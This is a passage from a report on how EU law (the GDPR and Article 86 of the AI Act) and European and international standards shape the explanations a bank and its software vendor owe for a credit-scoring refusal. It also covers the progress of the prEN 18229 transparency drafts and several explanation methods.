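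The words "actually applied" may prove the most demanding part of the judgment. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how its actual profiling reached its result, including any difference between that result and the favourable one it had sent the customer. A post-hoc explanation that misstates what a model did would arguably fail the same test, even if it was easy to read. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and a person may be unable to tell when a plausible explanation is wrong. She would have to rely on the data protection authority, which can demand the underlying information from the controller.

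Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets, as SCHUFA had. The judges held that a controller who believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. They also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a business or trade secret, because a legislature cannot decide that balance in advance. The same reasoning could limit exceptions under Article 86(2) of the AI Act, since those must also comply with EU law. Article 86 itself has no procedure for handling trade secrets.

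### How the two rights fit together

Radtke concludes that the GDPR now covers most of what Article 86 provides. In his view, Article 86 mainly adds an explanation of the system's role in the procedure, including how several AI systems interacted. He sees little difference in scope between the two rights, because almost every AI decision about a person involves processing personal data.

This gives too little weight to the word "solely" in Article 22. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person made real use of the output alongside other evidence, which the GDPR's right to an explanation may not cover. *Déjà vu?* (2025), an article comparing the two laws, more persuasively concludes that Article 86 complements the GDPR's protection. The table shows how the rights would probably apply to different refusals.

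| How the refusal came about | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86, once it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The software refuses the loan by itself | Yes | Only what the GDPR leaves out, mainly the system's role |
| An officer signs but almost always follows the score | Probably yes, after SCHUFA | Only what the GDPR leaves out |
| An officer weighs the score with other evidence | Uncertain, probably no | Yes |
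| Software sold only for holiday loans refuses one by itself | Yes | No, because the system is not high-risk |
| A bank relies heavily on a credit agency's score | Yes, from the agency | Doubtful, because the deployer did not take the final decision |

The third row implies that, until Article 86 applies, an applicant may be able to demand less explanation from a bank whose officers think carefully than from one whose officers approve whatever the software suggests. The GDPR leaves some room to argue otherwise. It requires information about the logic "at least" for solely automated decisions, which implies that controllers might sometimes owe it in other cases.

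Courts will probably use GDPR case law to interpret Article 86 of the AI Act. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025) argue in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* that it can help answer the many questions Article 86 leaves open. If courts do this, a formula will not count as a "clear and meaningful" explanation under Article 86, just as it does not satisfy the GDPR.

### What the bank must tell the applicant

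Suppose both laws apply, and the bank uses the version of the software that adds up several hundred decision trees. Its answer might read:

> We refused your loan because your credit score was 550 and we normally lend at 580 or above. Our software calculated the score from your application and your payment record. Two missed payments lowered it by about 70 points, and your short time in your current job by about 25. With one missed payment instead of two, you would have scored 585. A loan officer reviewed your application and could have overridden the score, but saw no reason to.

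The bank can write much of this without the vendor. It knows its own cut-off, the data it entered and what its officer did. It can also produce the counterfactual if the software lets it run the application again with one missed payment. With three hundred inputs, however, its staff would need help deciding which to change.

The estimates of 70 and 25 points have to come from the vendor's explanation function, and Article 13 does not clearly require one. The bank could leave them out if the rest of the letter explained the score well enough. It could not simply write that the applicant "did not meet our scoring criteria", because that would not explain how the software used her data.

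Counterfactuals can mislead when people treat them as advice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* gives the example of a bank that tells a 32-year-old to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. If she takes two years to save the money, she may assume the advice still holds, but with a complex model, being two years older could alone change the result. The paper proposes that providers attach a card stating the conditions under which the suggestion stays valid. A bank could then use the card in its answer under Article 86.

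The letter would be most useful to the applicant if her previous bank had recorded the missed payments by mistake. She could see that the refusal depended on them and have the record corrected under the GDPR. If the decision was solely automated and the bank relied on contract or consent, she could also contest the decision and ask for a person to review it.

If the vendor will not explain how the software produced the score, she can do little to compel the vendor. Article 86 gives her a claim only against the deployer, and her GDPR claim is against the controller. A vendor that sold the software but never handled her data is neither. The ruling against SCHUFA does not help her, because SCHUFA calculated the score itself. The bank therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to give reasons for individual scores and, if the vendor claims trade secrecy, to let the bank pass the disputed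 information to the authority or the court.

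## How do European standards give effect to the Act, and how far have they got?

The vendor of the credit-scoring software has to work out how much explanation the bank needs, because Article 13 sets the result but not the method. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the method. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them for the Act. *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a set of CEN-CENELEC training slides, describes legislation as mandatory and concerned with goals, and standards as voluntary and concerned with how to reach them. The standard on transparency, which would be the most useful to the vendor, was still a draft in November 2026.

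### From request to presumption of conformity

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The European Commission explained how their work acquires legal force in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard normally goes through six steps:

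1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request. It made the first one for AI, known as M/593, in May 2023, before the Act was final. In 2025 it replaced M/593 with M/613, which follows the final text.
2. Experts draft the standard in a joint committee, JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They advise on the law but do not vote or draft.
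3. CEN and CENELEC put the draft out to public enquiry. National standards bodies vote on it, and anyone with an interest can comment.
4. The committee deals with the comments, the national bodies hold a second, formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act and its own request.
6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

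The presumption of conformity starts only at the last step, once a standard has been cited. If the vendor follows a cited transparency standard, authorities must presume that its software meets the parts of Article 13 that the standard covers. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act, so the vendor can see how far the presumption extends. The vendor may comply in some other way, but then it has to show in the technical file how its software meets the requirements.

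After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can still object that it does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the transparency standard has to specify

On transparency, the 2023 request covered specifications for designing systems so that users can understand the output and use it properly, and for instructions for use, including how to distinguish the information that different kinds of user need. The 2025 request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the final Act, so the standards now also have to reflect the clauses on explaining and interpreting outputs that legislators added to Article 13 after the Commission's proposal.

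A standard of this kind could settle which systems need an explanation function and how much expertise vendors should assume their readers have, both of which the Act leaves open.

The European Commission will assess the AI standards with a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, so that a provider can show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. It should not interpret the law or repeat it inappropriately. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources.

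These criteria are hard to meet for transparency. A clause requiring "appropriate explanations for the deployer" would fail, since two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same screen complied. A clause might pass if it required the vendor to give a sample of loan officers the instructions and twenty test scores, and to show that most of them could identify the scores too close to the cut-off to be reliable. But the result would depend partly on who the officers were, and the standard is not supposed to regulate the bank's staff. The drafters therefore have to find properties of the software and its documents that predict whether people will understand them.

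### Providers that assess themselves

Precise clauses in the standards matter more than usual here because most providers assess their own compliance. Under Article 43, the provider of most Annex III systems, including credit scoring, carries out an internal check and signs a declaration of conformity before sale, with no examination by an outside body. Providers of biometric systems can assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards or specifications written by the Commission. Otherwise, they need a notified body.

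If the clause is vague, the credit-scoring vendor could judge its own explanations appropriate and still claim the presumption of conformity. An authority that later disagreed would have to argue against both the vendor's judgement and a standard the Commission had approved. If the clause is precise, the authority can repeat the vendor's test.

A precise clause may test only whether something is present, such as a list of the four inputs that lowered a score most, because that is easiest to check. A vendor could pass that check with a list that misstates what the model did. A useful clause would have to test whether the list is right, which is much harder to specify.

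### If the standards fail

If standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", and providers who follow them get the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning any, but would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient. It was considering other help for providers, such as guidance. Guidance would be quicker to produce, but providers who followed it would not gain the presumption.

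Many companies hoped to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system by using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards. They found problems with the standards' structure and scope, the level of detail in their technical requirements, and how they fitted together.

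### Missed deadlines and the first cited standard

CEN and CENELEC were originally due to deliver the standards by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research, they missed that deadline and then the August one set in the Commission's June 2025 update. The extension was unrealistic. CEN-CENELEC's internal procedure page, *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal*, recommends at least 50 weeks for drafting and another 18 for handling comments after the enquiry, not counting the enquiry itself.

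In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. One measure allows a draft that passes its enquiry vote to be published without a second, formal vote. This saves months, but if JTC 21 rewrites a clause on explanations in response to comments, the national bodies may never vote on the new wording.

Only EN 18286, the standard on quality management, has completed the standardisation process. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. National bodies had twelve weeks to vote and comment, and 17 partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, could also comment.

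Sources differ on when CEN and CENELEC published the first harmonised standard. European Parliament Research gives October 2026, but Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, already listed it as published in July. October is probably when the Official Journal cited the standard, since Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

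EN 18286 is of limited use for explanations because it supports Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its compliance work. The credit-scoring vendor could follow the standard fully and still gain no presumption that its software meets Article 13.

### One draft becomes three

The standards closest to Article 13 belong to the EN 18229 series, "AI trustworthiness framework". Drafts carry the prefix "prEN". The series initially covered logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a listing by Serbia's standards institute, includes all three subjects in the title of Part 1. It records that a comment period closed in November 2024 and gives 13 August 2025 as the target for the enquiry stage. The finished standard was also due that month.

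Part 2 was then a different project, on accuracy and robustness. The combined draft was still current in December 2025, when the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, referred readers to it. JTC 21 had begun to divide the draft by 11 March 2026. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records a new Part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight". By July, Part 1 covered only logging, Part 2 covered transparency and Part 3 covered human oversight.

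Until 2026, "prEN 18229-2" referred to the draft on accuracy and robustness, so it helps to check the title as well as the number when reading older commentary. The public listings don't include a reason for the split, but the Commission's criticism of the drafts' structure and scope may have contributed.

The scope also changed. The combined draft was to include a method for adapting its general requirements to particular stakeholders, domains or applications. The current summaries mention no such method and describe each part as "not specific to any particular sector".

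| Part | Subject | Article of the Act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Enquiry stage reached on 28 May 2026; listed publication date 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft; no public sign of an enquiry |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Enquiry opened in summer 2026; German comment period closed on 7 October |

Part 2 has probably not reached enquiry. National standards bodies put drafts out for comment when an enquiry opens. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the British comment draft of Part 3, appeared on 30 July, but no equivalent for Part 2 has been found. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a German technical association's article dated 3 November, still calls Part 2 a draft and does not mention an enquiry. Neither point is conclusive, because drafts carry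 the prefix "prEN" both before and during an enquiry.

Almost a year passed between the opening of the enquiry on EN 18286 and the announcement of its citation. If Part 2 takes about as long, its enquiry would have to open by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the rules start to apply to credit scoring in December 2027. Part 2 may attract more objections than EN 18286, which covers quality management, because its drafters have to decide how much providers should explain.

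### What the drafts contain

Almost nothing about the content of Part 2 is public. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry from an EU standardisation project, gives a two-sentence abstract. Part 2 will contain "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The word "requirements" matters because a provider can only claim conformity with a standard that contains them. The abstract does not indicate whether any of the requirements concern explanations of individual outputs.

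More of Part 1 is public. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a sample of the enquiry draft, requires a system to record events automatically, partly so that deployers can monitor it. The provider must decide how much traceability the system needs based on the harm it could cause. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must ensure that the logs survive until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights even if the person affected never learns of it, so undetected discrimination in lending would count.

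These logs would explain less than the word "traceability" suggests. In the draft, traceability under Article 12 means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was running as the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. In the loan case, they could use the logs to verify that the right version of the software had scored the applicant, but the logs would not have to show why she scored 550.

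Part 1 also relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft stage in spring 2026. It also describes how the work is divided under the Vienna Agreement, a 1991 arrangement between CEN and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to avoid duplicate standards. The international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European one links it to the Act so that it can support a presumption of conformity. JTC 21 could do the same for transparency, since ISO has already published standards on transparency and explainability.

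DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the table of contents for Part 3, from the German edition. The draft sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on overloaded overseers and on situations where nobody could intervene in time. Other clauses cover how an overseer can disregard, override or reverse an output, as the loan officer might.

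Two headings directly concern explanation. "Testing for automation bias" suggests that JTC 21 may ask for more than the awareness of this bias that Article 14 requires, so a vendor might have to test whether loan officers follow the system's scores when they are wrong. "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools" covers support for the people who oversee the system and material for training them.

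The section on interpretation can fill little more than a page, since it begins on page 21 and the next section begins on page 22. By comparison, the section on remote biometric identification runs from page 24 to page 26. A page is enough to require that a system help its overseers interpret outputs, but probably too little to specify how to choose or test an explanation method. If any of the three parts specifies this, it will have to be Part 2.

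### Who writes the standards?

The vendor's competitors, its customers and consumer groups all have an interest in what Part 2 requires, but outsiders cannot see who is arguing for what. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards, because they have legal effects and can affect fundamental rights. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, to have consultants disclose their clients, and to balance interests better on a committee that the group considered dominated by a few large companies.

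Two judgments of the Court of Justice support part of this argument. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards at issue. The European Commission accepted that the first judgment requires it to monitor the drafting in detail and to check the final drafts before citing them. But it argued that the second does not give the public access to drafts, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also could not disclose the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

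The dispute over industry influence is harder to settle because there is little evidence. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But it admitted having no official statistics, and the questionnaire results are behind a login. The "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and the complainant wanted those ties disclosed. A count of experts also does not show who has time to write clauses and attend every meeting.

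The Commission's stronger argument is that standardisation needs people who build such systems, and that companies are the main users of the standards. That is true, but the same companies would pay for any explanation function the standard required. There are some counterweights to the companies' influence. The EU funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests in standardisation. The consumer organisation, ANEC, receives about €1.37 million a year for all its work and has experts in every JTC 21 working group. Trade unions lead the committee's task group on inclusiveness.

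In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee. She also pointed out that the court has never ruled on whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission's distinction between drafts and cited standards is therefore a defensible reading, but no court has yet confirmed it.

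Anjinho decided case 1974/2025/MIK on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the case, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews their work before approving it. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

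The Commission can catch a weak standard in its review, but the public cannot learn from that review why the standard is weak or who wanted it that way. The suggestions come late for Parts 1 and 3, which have already gone out for comment. They could still affect Part 2 if the Commission acts on them before JTC 21 settles the text.

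## What do existing transparency and explainability standards specify?

The vendor in the loan case can get some help from existing documents while it waits for prEN 18229-2, the unfinished European standard on transparency. Since 2020, standards bodies and public authorities have published at least six documents on making AI systems transparent or explainable. Some define terms, some list what to disclose, and some describe how to plan and choose explanations. A standard could also state how good an explanation has to be, which would help the vendor most because it needs to know whether its software's estimates of lost points are accurate enough to show a loan officer.

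### Words with more than one meaning

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) is a technical specification on explainability from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The full text costs 204 Swiss francs, but a free sample contains the definitions, the opening clauses and a detailed table of contents. The specification defines explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. It doesn't distinguish explainability from interpretability, but it treats transparency as separate.

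IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), counts explainability as part of transparency. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the draft standard, specifies that explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can access.

Some of these definitions could confuse a vendor thinking of the AI Act. TS 6254 defines a "decision" as whatever the system produces to fulfil its task, such as a credit score of 550, whereas the decision under Article 86 is the bank's refusal to lend.

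The specification's definition of an explanation covers both "rationales" and "justifications". A rationale identifies something that affected the system's result. A justification only has to be sufficient for the result, whether or not the system used it. Suppose every applicant with less than €500 in savings scores below 580, and the woman in the loan case has €300. Her savings would justify the low score even if the software never used them. That explanation would not satisfy the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, so the bank needs rationales from its vendor.

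"User" is the most troublesome word because it can mean the person affected by a decision rather than the organization using the system. TS 6254 gives a loan applicant as an example of an end user. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), a study of how designers respond to IEEE 7001, reports that a credit-scoring scenario in that standard also treats loan applicants as users. Under the Act, the applicant is an affected person, and Article 13 concerns what the bank needs. A vendor could follow TS 6254 or IEEE 7001, write excellent explanations for applicants, and still leave the loan officer unable to tell when to distrust a score.

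### Lists of what to disclose

ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) is a taxonomy of the information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system. It has four levels: the system's context, the system as a whole, the models inside it, and the datasets. It describes how each item relates to the aims of different readers. For instance, a customer may want to know whether the system suits their situation, while an auditor checks whether it meets certain requirements. ISO charges 181 francs for the text, but the free sample lists all the headings.

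The table applies some of those headings to the version of the loan software that adds up several hundred decision trees. The entries are fictional.

| Level | Heading in ISO/IEC 12792 | What the vendor might write |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Consumer needs | A refused applicant may ask the lender for reasons and have wrong data corrected. |
| System | Precluded uses | Do not use the score for business loans, tenancies or job applications. |
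| System | Functional limitations | The system has no information on debts to friends or relatives. |
| System | System decomposition | One model calculates the score. A separate rule refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, whatever their score. |
| System | Comparison with alternative systems | In the paired test, our old scorecard gave the defaulter the lower score 76% of the time. This system does so 81% of the time. |
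| Model | Type of technology used | The model adds up the results of 400 decision trees. |
| Model | Features extracted from input data | Missed payments in the past 24 months, full years in the current job, and debt as a share of income. |
| Dataset | Data provenance | Eleven German and Austrian lenders supplied loan records for 2018 to 2024. |
| Dataset | Data biases and limitations | The data leave out everyone those lenders refused. |

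Some of this goes beyond Article 13, which does not require a comparison with other systems. But none of the headings covers the reasons for an individual output, so the vendor could fill in every one and the loan officer would still not know why this applicant scored 550.

The vendor could also leave most of the headings blank. Under ISO/IEC 12792, the four parts of the taxonomy "can be considered", and an organisation may weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure and withhold, for example, proprietary source code. That flexibility makes sense in a list meant for every kind of AI system, but the bank can enforce only the disclosures named in its contract.

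The taxonomy is also modular, so a vendor that builds software around another company's model can refer to that company's documentation for the model and write its own description of the system's intended and precluded uses.

For the applicant, the most useful list comes from the United Kingdom. In *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, its national institute for data science and AI, sort explanations into six types. In the loan case they would cover:

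- Rationale: why the bank refused the loan, in plain language.
- Responsibility: who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review.
- Data: what information about the applicant the bank used, and where it came from.
- Fairness: what the vendor and the bank did to prevent biased scores.
- Safety and performance: how accurate and reliable the scores are.
- Impact: how the bank considered the effects of its scoring on applicants.

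A letter listing the points an applicant lost for missed payments mainly gives her a rationale. Under the guidance, each organisation decides which types of explanation matter most in its setting. The guidance is non-statutory advice on UK data protection law, so it has no legal force in the EU, but a bank could still use it as a checklist for explanations under Article 86.

### Planning and choosing explanations

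TS 6254 mainly describes a process, covering what to consider at each stage of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. The vendor would first ask who needs an explanation and what they will do with it. A developer who wants to fix the software can use details of its inner workings that would mean nothing to an applicant. The vendor would then work out how much expertise the audience has, how complete and deep the explanation should be, and whether it should use numbers, text, pictures, examples or an interactive tool.

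The technical options fall into four families. The vendor could analyse the system's behaviour empirically, for instance by removing job length from the inputs and seeing how the scores change. It could add a post-hoc method, or use components that people can understand directly, such as the scorecard. It could also design the system to produce intermediate steps or reasons along with its result. The descriptions of these methods take up about 24 pages, while the clause on "AI subjects", the people a system affects, shares one page with clauses on seven other roles.

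The specification advises that an explanation for an end user can favour aspects of the input that the person understands and controls, and can put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This makes sense for a person who wants to know what to do next, but the advice deserves caution because it can leave out grounds for suspecting discrimination. If the applicant's postcode also lowered her score by 30 points, for example, an explanation restricted to things she can easily change would not mention it.

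The specification has an annex on such dangers. In ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft, its headings include over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload.

IEEE 2894, published in 2024, is an "architectural framework" for explainable AI that covers similar topics. Its official scope includes a definition of explainable AI, the types of method and the situations each suits, and ways to evaluate performance. It is a guide, the IEEE's term for a document that suggests approaches without firmly recommending one, so it contains no requirements for the vendor to meet. So far, little public evidence shows that developers use IEEE 2894 or TS 6254.

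### A scale from 0 to 5

IEEE 7001, published in March 2022 and free to read, sets transparency requirements for autonomous systems of all kinds, from care robots to software that recommends loans. *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, a summary from the IEEE's standards arm (IEEE SA), describes the standard as a tool for assessing, measuring and improving transparency during development. IEEE SA also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, that covers transparency.

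The standard defines separate levels of transparency for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The table shows what the levels for users could mean in the loan case, where the loan officer is the user.

| Level | What users must get | What the vendor might supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | A score and no documentation |
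| 1 | Accessible information with scenarios and general principles of operation | A guide with six worked applications and the score each one receives |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A practice mode in which officers score invented applicants |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's latest activity | A "Why this score?" button: two missed payments cost about 70 points, and a short time in the job about 25 |
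| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of its activity in a given situation | A "What if?" box: with one missed payment instead of two, the score would be 585 |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A commentary that changes as the officer fills in the form and gives new staff more detail |

Level 4 in IEEE 7001 is close to the counterfactual explanation that the CJEU suggested, but the standard's credit-scoring scenario recommends only levels 1 to 3 for users. A vendor that followed the scenario might therefore leave out the feature that would best help a bank answer an applicant.

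The scales for the other groups would lead to different features. Winfield and colleagues describe draft levels for robots in which level 4 for accident investigators requires the robot to log the reasons for its high-level decisions. An equivalent log in the loan software would record why the applicant scored 550, which goes beyond the draft European logging standard.

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for only one group, so the vendor could qualify with a guide for loan officers alone. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and want developers to report the levels for every group along with the evidence. They illustrate this with a fictional robot teddy bear. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual and an interactive online guide, but only level 1 for the public because it just tells them that it is a robot.

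The scale does not specify which level a system needs. Winfield and colleagues suggest choosing the level by assessing ethical risks, and they see value in making developers justify the levels they leave out. In their second example, the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner leaves out a "why did you do that?" function because the machine has only a few behaviours. Leaving it out would be hard to justify for that reason if a vendor's model combined 400 decision trees.

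### What designers made of the levels

The best evidence on whether IEEE 7001 works in practice is discouraging. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them. They gave each interviewee a scenario from the standard, either credit scoring or content moderation, and one of the three transparency levels the standard recommends for it. Only four found the level appropriate, while eleven thought it suitable under certain conditions and seven rejected it. All the interviewees given the credit scenario found the levels incomplete, unrealistic or unsuited to the setting.

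One product manager in finance objected that level 1 would not tell refused applicants how to improve their score. The objection is partly an argument for level 4, which the researchers did not show to interviewees because the scenario does not recommend it. Other complaints were about the wording. An engineer said he could not tell whether he had provided "accessible information", because the level did not specify who the users were or what they needed to know.

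The order of the levels was also doubtful. IEEE 7001 presents each level as typically harder to achieve than the one before, but half the survey respondents who rated level 2 found it difficult, compared with about a third for level 3. In the loan case, the practice mode might well be harder for the vendor to provide than the "Why this score?" button.

These results come mostly from participants in Europe, many of them at small French companies. Schor and colleagues interviewed them in late 2021 about a draft, but report no relevant changes in the published version. The study did not test whether the levels help users. It may matter more for the AI Act that 18 of the 22 interviewees did not use standards when designing what users see, and that several did not know what a standard was. The presumption of conformity would give them a stronger reason to look at a harmonised standard.

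IEEE 7001 and TS 6254 both sort transparency by audience, an approach that is open to question. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of generative AI, found that end-users, policymakers and builders wanted broadly similar things from transparency, but that current practices served them unequally. Across 13 features, the average gap in transparency was 35 points for end-users and 17 for builders. Only 28% of end-users thought current practices reflected their goals very well, compared with 53% of builders. The results may not hold for credit scoring, but they are a reason not to assume that non-experts want less information. A loan officer may want to know as much about a score's limits as the vendor's engineers do, explained in terms she understands.

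### Is there a pass mark?

None of the six documents appears to set a minimum quality for explanations. IEEE 7001 comes closest, because its levels are meant to be measurable and testable. But as Winfield and colleagues describe it, the test is whether the required feature is demonstrably present. An assessor can confirm that the loan software has a "Why this score?" button without finding out whether the reasons it displays are correct.

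The standard defines transparency as the transfer of truthful information, so a vendor that knowingly supplied false reasons would not comply. It is less clear whether a vendor would comply if the button named the wrong main reason for one applicant in twenty, because the levels include no acceptable error rate and no method for measuring one. They also do not rule out selective answers. One engineer whom Schor and colleagues interviewed imagined a company that had three or four reasons for refusing a loan and deliberately gave the most offensive one.

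The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses accuracy more directly. Its 2021 report NISTIR 8312, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, says that a system should give reasons or evidence for its outputs, that the intended audience should be able to understand these explanations, that the explanations should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and that the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. Under the third principle, explanation accuracy, the loan software could predict a default correctly and still fail because it gave the wrong reasons. Under the fourth, the software might decline to score an applicant with almost no credit history. The report has some influence because NIST's later AI Risk Management Framework refers readers to it, but the principles are voluntary and have no thresholds.

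One term in TS 6254, "behavioural accuracy", could support a threshold. It means the match between the results that an explanation leads to and the system's decisions. If someone used the vendor's explanations to predict the outcome of 100 applications and got 93 right, behavioural accuracy would be 93%. The paid text of the specification also has a clause of two or three pages on evaluating explanations. Any figure there would probably be advisory, because the document offers guidance.

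This gap exists partly because the drafters disagreed about what to measure. Winfield and colleagues report discussions about whether a plain record of events is enough or people need an explanation in context. An explanation is more useful to a non-expert, but it is the system's interpretation of events and can add errors or bias.

Checking for presence is also easier. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* divides its compliance checks into controls, such as documents and procedures, and tests of how a system behaves. All seven of its checks on human oversight are controls.

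### How far the documents help with Article 13

The table compares the six documents with the contents of the instructions for use.

| Document | What it standardises | Form | Parts of Article 13(3) it helps with | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Vocabulary and content of disclosure | Optional list in an international standard | Purpose (b)(i), accuracy (b)(ii), data (b)(vi), computing needs (e), logs (f) | Reasons for individual outputs |
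| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Vocabulary and process | Guidance | Explaining and interpreting outputs (b)(iv) and (vii), technical aids to interpretation (d) | A required level of quality |
| IEEE 7001 | Content of disclosure, in levels | Requirements | Explaining and interpreting outputs (b)(iv) and (vii), logs (f) | Whether the explanations are accurate |
| IEEE 2894 | Process | Guide | Explaining outputs (b)(iv) | Any obligation to explain |
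| NISTIR 8312 | Vocabulary and principles | Voluntary report | Limits and risks (b)(ii) and (iii), explaining outputs (b)(iv) | Tests and thresholds |
| ICO and Turing guidance | Content of explanations to individuals | Advice | Little directly, but more with Article 86 | What a vendor owes its customer |

A vendor could sensibly combine these standards, using the headings of ISO/IEC 12792 to organise its instructions, building the features at levels 3 and 4 of IEEE 7001, and using TS 6254 to choose a method for producing the reasons. It would still need its own way to show that the reasons were right, and it would have to add accuracy figures for particular groups, such as applicants under 25, where Article 13 requires them.

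Following all six would not give the vendor a presumption of conformity, because none of them is a cited harmonised standard. This is true even of ISO/IEC 12792, which is already a European standard. CEN approved it without changes in August 2025, and national standards bodies had to adopt it by May 2026. Its European foreword does not mention the AI Act, and neither of its two annexes matches its clauses to the Act's articles.

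Even if the Commission wanted to cite this wording, nobody could verify compliance with a list of things to consider. JTC 21 worked with ISO and IEC on the taxonomy and could reuse its terms in prEN 18229-2, but would have to write the requirements itself. For now, the vendor can cite the international documents in its technical file as evidence of good practice, while showing separately that its software meets Article 13.

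## How do the main explanation methods work?

A vendor that wants to give loan officers reasons for individual scores can build an interpretable model or add a post-hoc method to a complex one. The best-known post-hoc methods are SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations. Each explains a different aspect of the same score, so they can identify different inputs even when all are correct.

### Models that people can read

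With the scorecard, the loan officer could see how the software reached a score. A small decision tree is just as easy to follow. It might refuse anyone who has missed more than one payment in two years, then refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and accept the rest. The officer finds the reason for a refusal by following the applicant's branch of the tree. The training algorithm chooses the questions and cut-offs that best separate past borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid.

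Additive models are more flexible. They calculate a score as

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

where β₀ is a starting value and each f is a curve for one input. In a scorecard the curves are straight lines. In an additive model, the curve for income might rise steeply up to €30,000 and then flatten. The officer reads one number off each curve and adds them up. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, builds its curves from many small decision trees and can add terms for pairs of inputs, such as income and debt together.

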